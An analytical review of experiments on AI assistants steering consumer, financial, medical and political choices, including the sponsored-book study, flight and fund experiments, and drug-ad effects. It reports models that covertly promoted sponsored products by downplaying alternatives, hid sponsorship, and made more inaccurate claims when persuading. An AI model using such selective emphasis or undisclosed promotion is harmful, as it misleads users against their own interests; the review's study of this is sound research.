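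OpenAI's rule may have a gap, because the agenda behind the answer belongs to a sponsor, not to the assistant. OpenAI lets companies that build products on its models override most of the Model Spec's guidelines within limits it sets. A retailer might tell its assistant to talk mainly about the Birch laptop. The Model Spec separately rules out using the models for large-scale manipulation, but a few vague descriptions of rival laptops might not count. Anthropic's constitution is firmer, because it lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses but doesn't let them have it deceive users or manipulate them against their interests.

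The constitution also covers influence that doesn't depend on false beliefs. Under it, Claude should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Crisp's complaint that people can't weigh an influence they are unaware of. The constitution accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This standard has the same weakness as Arrington's test, because the conversations may also have shaped the endorsement.

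OpenAI has separate principles for advertising in ChatGPT. CIPPIC, a law clinic at the University of Ottawa, lists them as mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. Answer independence would bar the payment from affecting the comparison of the two laptops. It is less clear how this principle applies to the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI began testing in September, because the conversation there is itself part of the advertisement.

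Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others.

| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI labels ads and keeps them apart from answers | They can look at the screen |
| OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics | They can ask about many such topics and record where ads appear |
| Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers | They can compare answers, but can't see what caused any differences |
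| OpenAI doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent | They can measure how long people use it, but not what OpenAI trained it to do |
| OpenAI's models don't steer users by selective emphasis | They can compare answers with the facts about each product |
| Claude doesn't create false impressions from true statements | They can test what users believe afterwards, but can't easily show intent |
| Claude carries no ads | They can see visible ads, but not a hidden payment |

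The promise about ads and answers matters most for the laptop user, and it is among the hardest to check. Schneier, in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, reports widespread speculation among users who think they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. They could be wrong, since an assistant may recommend a popular laptop only because reviewers like it. A vague description of the Alder could likewise come from a payment, a shortage of reviews or chance.

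The promises have some legal force in the United States. If a company falsely says that advertisers don't influence its assistant, the FTC can treat the statement itself as deceptive, without showing what any user came to believe about the Alder. It can also demand internal documents that would show whether the payment affected the answer.

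## What happens when an assistant is told to sell?

Users can't tell from a vague description of the Alder whether a payment influenced it. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the assistant themselves. They decide which products to promote, write the assistant's instructions and see what people choose. Salvi and colleagues did this with books in January and February 2026.

### The book experiment

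The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, and expected to receive it after the study. Some used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b).

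For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five books that matched it best, and the software randomly marked one of the five as sponsored. The search page showed ten books at a time and marked two as sponsored. Someone who chose at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
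| Search | Put them at the top of each page | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Persuading chat | Tried to convince people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Labelled chat | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Subtle chat | Tried to convince people without their noticing | 40.7% | 14.6% |

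Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two versions could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points. All five models followed it, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although both companies' published rules treat selective emphasis as a form of steering or deception. The differences between the models were small enough to be chance. The instructions included a statement that the models were part of an experiment, which may have made them more likely to comply.

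The labels and the warning may have helped a little. Participants in the labelled chat chose a sponsored book at a rate 5.7 points lower than those in the persuading chat, with a 95% range from 12.6 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and subtle versions two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable. Even with the labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

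Few people noticed the selling. Those who did could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured, and in the persuading chat they were right 80% of the time. In the labelled chat, 39.9% of people answered yes when the survey asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Some of the other 60% may have seen that a book was sponsored and still thought the advice about it was fair.

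### How the chatbots sold the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' language into 11 tactics and measured how much more often each chatbot used a tactic for sponsored books than for the rest. The persuading chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost never for the rest, a gap of 96 points. They seldom made claims about a sponsored book that the catalogue showed to be false, and the gap for such claims was only 3 points.

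Three other tactics had the clearest statistical links to what people chose.

| Tactic | Gap in the persuading chat | Gap in the subtle chat | Estimated effect on choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 points | 38 points | 21 points |
| Describing the other books flatly | 42 points | 8 points | 19 points |
| Tying the sponsored book to the user's own tastes | 65 points | 33 points | 12 points |

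The last column compares a chatbot that treats all books alike with one that uses the tactic as one-sidedly as possible. These figures help explain why the subtle chat sold less. The gap for flat descriptions was 34 points smaller in the subtle chat, which accounts for about 6 points of lost sales (0.34 × 19). The other two tactics account for about 4 points each. With all 11 tactics included, Salvi and colleagues attribute 11.8 points of the 20.5-point difference between the two versions to the change in tactics.

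The first two tactics are the ones the assistant used on the Alder. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded users more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, which left few conversations without praise for comparison, so even a large effect of praise could go undetected. The chatbots also chose their own tactics in each conversation. If they hedged more with users who were easier to sway, the table would overstate the effect of hedging.

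### What random sponsorship shows

In a real shop, heavy promotion can be a sign of a good product, for the reasons Nelson gave. Here a random draw decided which books to promote, so on average the sponsored books were as good as the others on the list and suited readers equally well. The rise from 27% to 61% therefore can't have come from the chatbots finding people better books.

The readers may still have learned something. Suppose all five books on a list look worth $5 to a reader, and the chatbot gives a full and honest description of one. The description is equally likely to show that the book is worth $7 to the reader or only $3. The reader will choose it if it's worth $7 and choose one of the others if it's worth $3. The book's chance of being chosen rises from 20% to 50%, and the reader gains $1 on average. So fuller information about a book picked at random can greatly increase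 its sales without misleading anyone or changing anyone's tastes.

But in that example half of the descriptions discouraged the reader, whereas the persuading chatbots had instructions to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" every time. They gave most of their caveats about the other books. Readers who thought these descriptions were fair would overrate the sponsored book, like the laptop buyer who hears only about the four tests that the Birch won. So some of the influence was probably misleading, even where every sentence was true.

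Anand and Shachar's test would help here. If the chatbots had informed people, readers whose requests didn't match the sponsored book well should have become less likely to choose it. Salvi and colleagues measured fit only by asking people how confident they were that the book suited them. The average answer was about 3.8 out of 5 in every version. This is only partly reassuring, because they had just heard the sales pitch and hadn't read the book.

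### Did people value what they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. About 33% kept the book after using the search page and 38% after the persuading chat, and the differences among all five versions were small enough to be due to chance. If the chatbots had talked people into books they didn't really want, more people should have taken the money after the chats, so Salvi and colleagues take this result as evidence of "genuine conviction".

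People's response to the offer is good evidence that they weren't just agreeing with the chatbot to finish the task. But the offer came right after the conversation, so the response, like a satisfaction rating, measures the choice against their later tastes (the subsequent standard). It also reflects any false beliefs they still held, since someone who wrongly believed that a thriller had won a prize would want to keep it.

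The offer also compares the book with a dollar instead of with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $2 but would have valued another at $3. Because of the chatbot, this reader gets a dollar's worth less enjoyment, but they would keep either book rather than take the dollar.

Most participants cared so little about their books that they took the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. A small loss among the people the chatbot swayed would also be hard to detect, because the keep rate is averaged over all participants. Compared with search, the persuading chat moved about 39 people in every 100 to a sponsored book. If those 39 had become 12 percentage points less likely to keep their choice, the overall rate would have fallen by less than 5 points, which is just within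 the study's margin of error. The rate rose slightly, so the results don't suggest such a loss, but they don't rule it out.

### What changed after the debriefing

Salvi and colleagues then told participants what the experiment was about and which books it had promoted, and let them choose again. This is an informed-revision test, which counts how many people change their choice once they know how it was influenced.

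| Version | Kept the book before | Kept the book after | Switched from book to cash | Switched from cash to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
| Persuading chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
| Subtle chat | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

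The rate fell by about 5 points in all three persuading versions and by 1.2 points with search, though the smaller drop could be chance. The 5-point drop understates how often people changed their minds, because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after the persuading chat, 26 gave it up, or about one in six. With search, about one in 13 did.

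So learning about the promotion mattered to some people, though it is less clear why. They may have stopped believing the chatbot's descriptions, which would mean mistaken beliefs had affected their choice. Or they may still have expected to enjoy the book but disliked having been manipulated, as Crisp would expect. The neutral chat gives some support to the second explanation. Its chatbot hadn't slanted any descriptions, so the debriefing gave people little reason to think less of their book, yet the keep rate still fell by 3.2 points. The difference between this fall and the one in the persuading chat could be due to chance.

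The labelled chat is also puzzling if people were correcting for the chatbot's motive. Those participants knew about the sponsorship from the start and could have allowed for it when they chose, yet their keep rate fell just as much. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, told people more than the labels had. The debriefing may also have encouraged them to feel manipulated.

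Five in six of those who had kept their book after the persuading chat still kept it. Their tastes may have changed in a way they were happy with, but there are other explanations. The debriefing told them which books the chatbot had promoted, but not which of its claims about those books were wrong or what it had left out about the others. A reader who had come to think a rival book was dull would probably still think so. Many may also have kept their book because it was one of the closest matches to their request, and so a reasonable choice anyway. The only alternative offered was a dollar, so anyone who now wanted a different book had no way to show it.

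### Why the experiment can't separate beliefs from weights

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a crime novel. The chatbot says an unsponsored one is well written "but takes its time", and the reader chooses the sponsored thriller. If the unsponsored novel is slow, the reader may have learned something useful. If it isn't, the chatbot has misled the reader. The reader may also have known the novel was slow and not minded until the chatbot presented slowness as a drawback, which would change how much weight the reader gives to pace. Salvi and colleagues would record the same choice, the same tactic and probably the same decision about the dollar in all three cases.

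To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to know what readers believed about each book, and how much they cared about pace, before and after the conversation. In the survey before the task, they did ask people to pick the factors that mattered most to them in choosing a book, such as the author, the genre or reviews. But the list didn't include features such as pace or style, and the survey afterwards didn't repeat the question.

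Changed beliefs seem the more likely explanation for most of the effect. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, so participants depended on the chatbot for most of what they knew about unfamiliar titles. The whole study typically took 11 minutes, which is little time to change what someone wants from a novel. The tactics most strongly linked to people's choices were also mostly about particular books, and a chatbot can make one novel look dull without changing how much the reader minds dullness. But this is an inference from the setting that the experiment didn't test.

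The setting also limits what we can conclude about other purchases. People chose one kind of product, in one session, and paid nothing for it. Someone about to spend $800 on a laptop would probably check other sources and might resist the selling more. Repeated use could strengthen or weaken the effect, since people may come to trust an assistant more or may learn to recognise its habits. A real sponsor would also try to reach the people most likely to want its book instead of promoting it at random, which could make the promotion more effective but could also make the recommendations more useful.

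### Reversing the sales pitch

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar effect with an older model. Participants chose between two products with help from a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, which asked about their preferences and quietly steered some of them towards the first product and others towards the second. Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it.

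This is a sponsor-swap test. The products and the kinds of people stay the same, and only the favoured option changes, so the difference in choices can't come from one product being better. The test also shows that some of the advice was bad for the people who followed it. Unless the two products are equally good for them, someone who would buy whichever one the assistant favours gets the worse product in one of the two cases, judged by any single set of tastes.

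The test doesn't show how the assistant changed participants' minds. They rated a product 19% more attractive when the assistant favoured it, but that could reflect a change in what they believed about the product or in what they wanted. The assistant was instructed not to lie, so the effect didn't require lying. Because the purchase was hypothetical, the size of the effect is less certain than in the book experiment.

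In this experiment 61% of participants noticed the steering, far more than in any version of the book experiment. Steering may be easier to spot with only two products, and the surveys also asked different questions. The assistant still had a clear effect on participants who noticed, though a smaller one than on those who didn't. This fits the book experiment, where most people who saw labelled recommendations still chose a sponsored book.

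### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Both experiments were set in a shop, where people might expect some selling. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues instead built a general-purpose chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers to everyday requests. It guessed the user's interests, age and personality from the conversation, then picked a product related to the topic. A user who asked for travel ideas might get a detailed plan for a trip to Japan because the advertiser was a Japanese tourist organisation.

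The 179 participants each used one of three versions of the chatbot, with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. People rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the answers without any. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. But about half of the people who used the labelled version didn't notice any advertisements. Many noticed products in the answers without thinking of them as advertising.

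The higher ratings could mean that the advertisements were useful, since a named product or a specific destination may help more than general advice. But the advertisements didn't make the chatbot more capable, and they lowered some of its scores on standard language model tests by about 2%. A company that relied on user ratings to decide whether advertisements were harming its assistant might therefore conclude that they were improving it.

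Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, but not whether they bought anything. In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026), two of the researchers report that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions. These self-reports are weak evidence, because someone who hasn't noticed an advertisement can't say how it affected them.

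### When the instruction to sell is weaker

The book chatbots had firm instructions to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when a company only suggests that they favour its sponsors. In the study, 23 models acted as booking assistants and chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Their instructions asked them to prioritise the sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them. No real customers took part.

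Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the book experiment, 68% of the people who talked to the persuading version of Claude Opus 4.5 chose a sponsored book. The 28% counts recommendations and the 68% counts people's choices, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model that holds back under a mild instruction may not under a stronger one.

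The models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. This could be considerate, because an extra $300 does more harm to someone with little money. A company could also see it as charging more to those who can pay.

The models rarely lied about the flights, but some used much more flattering language for the sponsored one or left out its price when the comparison was unfavourable. They also often failed to say that the airline was a sponsor. GPT-5.1 omitted this in 89% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 omitted it in 98%, even though it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight.

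The harm to users is clearer with the flights than with the books. One of the five books might suit a reader as well as another, but hardly anyone would want to pay almost double for an equivalent flight. The experiment can't show how many customers would have accepted the recommendation, or what they would have believed about the flights afterwards.

### When there is no instruction at all

An advertisement can affect an assistant's advice even if nobody asks the assistant to promote anything. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai asked 12 models to choose a treatment for each of 33 written medical cases. In some trials, a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came just before the case. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35%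 of the time without it. The researchers analysed 258,559 responses, so the difference is not plausibly due to chance.

The advertisement described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the study, the effect was more than 20 points for Google's three models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Explanations for choosing the advertised drug repeated about 53% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19% in the other answers. Only 30% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement.

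A patient who read one of these answers would therefore see a medical argument without knowing that it came from a drug company. Doctors reading it might not object, because the advertisements often shifted the recommendation from one suitable drug to another. They didn't clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. If two drugs work equally well, the patient may lose nothing, but the advertised one could cost more or have side effects the patient would mind.

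The 12.6-point rise measures a change in what models recommend. The researchers didn't examine whether patients asked for the drug, whether doctors prescribed it or what either believed about it. They also put the advertisement in the text that the model read. An advertisement that a company adds to the screen after the model has written its answer couldn't affect that answer, although it might affect later ones if the company fed it back into the conversation.

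## Do assistants change what people value, or only what they believe?

A patient who asks for an advertised drug may believe that it works better, or may have come to care more about something it offers, such as taking one pill a day instead of three. Research on opinions and advice seldom separates changes in belief from changes in values. Most experiments record only how far people agree with a statement or which option they pick. Only a few measure values directly or use a choice that a change in values couldn't explain.

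### A choice that tastes can't explain

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Each fund took a fixed commission from every payment and a percentage of the final balance, so each payment ended up worth

(payment − commission) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth

where growth is the same for both funds. Suppose fund A charges $1 and 4%, and fund B charges $3 and 1%. Before growth, a payment of $100 leaves 99 × 0.96 = $95.04 in A and 97 × 0.99 = $96.03 in B. A payment of $50 leaves $47.04 in A and $46.53 in B. For any given payment, one fund is better whatever the market does, but most people can't see at a glance which one it is.

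Compared with no advice, a chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when told to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when told to promote the worse one. It was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

Anyone who wants more money should prefer the better fund, however they feel about risk. So changed beliefs almost certainly explain both results, and the same chatbot informed some people and misled others. People in either group may not have learned anything about fees, since they could have taken the chatbot's word for which fund was better.

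### Attitudes to a policy

Political opinions are harder to interpret because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the policy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved people about 9 points further than a control group.

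Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

But the fact-heavy strategy also made the most persuasive models less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims with the fact-heavy strategy | Accurate claims with other strategies |
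|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. A participant in the most persuasive conditions therefore received about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, instead of 4.7 and 0.9. The number of accurate claims more than tripled, while the number of inaccurate ones rose about sevenfold. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

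The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, because if false claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, they weren't telling the two apart.

Even the true claims were one-sided, because the researchers assigned each model a position regardless of which side had the better case. Such claims can still mislead, just as an account of only the four laptop tests that the Birch won would.

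The conversations gave people information, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured only agreement with each policy, so we can't tell whether the influence was informative, misleading or persuasive. Suppose a chatbot argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre, and a participant's agreement rises from 40 to 50. The participant may now expect the charge to clean the air more than they did before, or may care more about clean air. To tell these apart, researchers could ask how much cleaner the participant expects the air to be, and whether they have become keener on other policies that would clean it, such as a ban on wood stoves.

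The success of facts suggests that chatbots are more likely to have changed people's beliefs than their values. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of moral values the listener already holds, was one of the less successful strategies and did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But because it appeals to existing values, its poor results don't show that a chatbot can't change them.

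### Influence without new facts

Assistants don't influence people only through facts. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the experiment on personalised advice, 240 American investors ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers hid the companies' names but used real figures, which supported more than one sensible ranking. They varied two kinds of tailoring separately. Style-based tailoring matched the chatbot's manner to the user's personality. Context-based tailoring tied its arguments to the user's job, income, household and values, for example by saying "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

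| Kind of tailoring | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Context | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The effect of style could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Context clearly had an effect, even though the chatbot used the same evidence about the companies with and without it. Participants who got context felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct.

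On average, context-based tailoring couldn't have informed people about which stock suited their lives, because the researchers had assigned the chatbot's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of who the user was. The chatbot would have used the same person's job and income to argue for whichever order it had been given.

We can't tell whether the tailoring changed anyone's weights, because the researchers asked about participants' values only at the start, for the chatbot to use. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, and context-based tailoring had no clear effect on those ratings. The tailoring may mostly have tipped close decisions, and no real money was at stake.

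People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

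Both groups got replies from the same source, so the difference between them came from what people thought they were talking to. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their own side. Someone who doesn't argue back may overlook those reasons, as a laptop buyer may forget about battery life if nobody mentions it, and so may change their opinion without having corrected any mistake.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

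A writing assistant can also influence which reasons people consider. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions influenced what they wrote, and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side.

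*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Suppose a writer believes that social media keeps families in touch and also spreads rumours. If the assistant keeps suggesting sentences about families, the writer can sincerely accept every one and finish with a more favourable view of social media. The writer's beliefs about families and rumours need not change, and the writer may not care more about families the next day.

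According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most people didn't notice the influence of a biased writing assistant and that warning them didn't reduce it. The assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did when presented as fixed text.

Text written with AI help is poor evidence of what its author thinks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of the false impressions the AI created, but still preferred the AI-assisted versions. Surveying people after they write, as Jakesch and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence of a change in attitude, though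 it still doesn't show whether beliefs or weights changed.

### Measuring values directly

Rahman and colleagues did measure values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner like. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how closely they resembled descriptions of people with different priorities.

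Participants responded to the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

The researchers subtracted each person's average rating for social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from their average rating for personal values, such as success and independence. At the start, all the groups rated social values slightly higher. After the second dilemma, people who talked to a chatbot had shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who read the summary. After the third, this difference had almost disappeared.

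Nearly all of the shift came from participants giving higher priority to success and status. Their ratings for concern for others hardly fell, so they seem to have cared about other people almost as much as before. This still counts as a change in weights, because people's choices depend on how the weights compare.

The chatbots may not have caused the shift by favouring personal values. Talking to a chatbot took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time could have contributed. The chatbots could also raise new considerations, whereas the summary only restated what was in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect Western priorities, since all three moved people in the same direction, but they didn't test this. They also didn't record which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed any of the advice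 they gave.

A brief shift can still matter if the person decides while it lasts. Someone who accepts the job before closing the chat may find it hard to reverse that decision once their usual priorities return.

### Does regular use change more?

Other research suggests that deliberate attempts to change people can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people value helping others, still had detectable effects four weeks later. They also describe work by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. But a moral judgement about a particular case also depends on beliefs, so it can change without a change in values.

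Studies of repeated use have mostly followed people's relationship with AI rather than their wider values. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalised. However, the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) covers a year, but it examines how people's reasons for using AI relate to later problematic use.

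*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a lasting change in preferences. In this 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, 981 people had a short conversation with an AI every day. People whose conversations turned personal came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for talking about personal matters.

This may be a case of learning. Emotional support from an AI is an experience good, meaning that people have to try it to judge its quality, and those who do may find it better than they expected. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI or a person, regardless of which they had asked for. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human.

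Those shorter experiments also came close to separating beliefs from weights. Beforehand, participants rated how supportive, non-judgemental and confidential they expected an AI and a human to be, how good they expected each one's advice to be, and how important each of these qualities was to them. Afterwards they rated their partner on the same qualities, but not how important the qualities were. If the researchers had asked about importance again, they could have seen whether people had learned that AI is less judgemental or had started to mind judgement more.

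### How much of this carries over to ordinary life?

One reason for scepticism is that the effects fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Lin and colleagues also found that effects on voters partly lasted more than a month. That is a long time for the effects of a single short conversation to last, but in ordinary life people would also hear the other side.

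Researchers also pay people to take part in their studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Even a persuasive chatbot saves a campaign only a quarter to a half of its costs, because the campaign still has to find people willing to talk to it.

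This argument is much weaker for an assistant that people already use. Someone who asks it which job to take has already given it their attention and probably wants a long answer.

There is also experimental evidence that AI can change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that people who talked to an AI gave away about 15p more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional canvassers. But the petition experiments found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a 9-point shift in agreement is a poor guide to how much people's behaviour will change.

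None of this shows whether years of conversations change people's values. A shift that fades after one conversation might come back with each new one, and then build up or weaken as people get used to the assistant. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people's values many times and compare the results with those of people who, for reasons unrelated to their values, use assistants less.

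### What users say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. While 265 people (18%) opposed AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, only 12 wanted AI to influence them.

The survey behind the 18% figure didn't ask about influence specifically, so people who didn't mention it may have objected to it too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also put complaints about bias in the same category, so some of the 265 may have been thinking of political slant rather than attempts to change their minds. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately about which categories applied.

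Some respondents wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". They seem to dislike an assistant that takes sides, but they probably wouldn't object if it corrected a mistake about a laptop's battery, even though the correction might change what they bought.

An assistant can change what people care about without taking sides. The chatbots in the values experiment had instructions not to recommend anything, yet their users' priorities shifted. The users rated the chatbots favourably, and their ratings didn't predict whose priorities had changed.

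## Which tests could be run on an assistant, and what would each miss?

Since users' ratings don't show whose priorities have changed, researchers have to measure beliefs, weights and choices separately. Most experiments on assistants have measured only one or two of these. Researchers could measure all three in a single trial, then use the sponsor-swap and informed-revision tests to learn more about what caused the changes.

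### One trial in five steps

Suppose researchers want to know how an assistant influences people who are choosing between two laptops, X and Y.

1. Before the conversation, they ask each person what they believe about the laptops, measure the person's weights, and record which laptop the person would buy.
2. They tell the assistant that one of the two makers is its sponsor, picking the maker at random for each person.
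3. After the conversation, they repeat the measurements and count how many people switched in each direction.
4. They compare people who have used both laptops with people who have used neither.
5. They tell everyone how the assistant tried to influence them, and let them choose again.

Beliefs are fairly easy to record. Researchers can ask people how long X runs on a charge and compare the answers with a battery test. Weights are harder to measure, because choices between real laptops reveal only the weight multiplied by the believed level. Conjoint analysis can avoid this problem. As *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) describes it, people choose among products with varying attributes, and their choices show which features matter most to them. If one card describes an eight-hour laptop weighing 1.5 kilos and another a six-hour laptop weighing 1.2 kilos, everyone has the same facts, so their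 choices depend mainly on how much they value battery life and lightness. The laptops should be imaginary, so that a new opinion of X or Y doesn't affect the answers. The method is slow and expensive, and typically needs hundreds of respondents and several weeks for one product.

Asking people how much battery life matters to them would be easier, but they may not choose accordingly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the importance people say they give to qualities of AI responses with the weights implied by their ratings. A mismatch could arise because the weights vary with the request. Someone may care about battery life when planning a trip but hardly think about it when working at a desk.

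Researchers therefore need to know how much the answers would change anyway. They could have a comparison group talk to the assistant about something else, such as cooking. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, includes such a group because extreme answers tend to drift back towards the average. It also varies whether people rate a belief before or after explaining their evidence for it, since explaining it can make them reconsider.

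For the fourth step, researchers could lend both laptops to a randomly chosen half of the participants for a week. Without random selection, people who already liked a laptop would be more likely to have used it, the same problem Ackerberg faced with yogurt buyers.

### Three invented assistants

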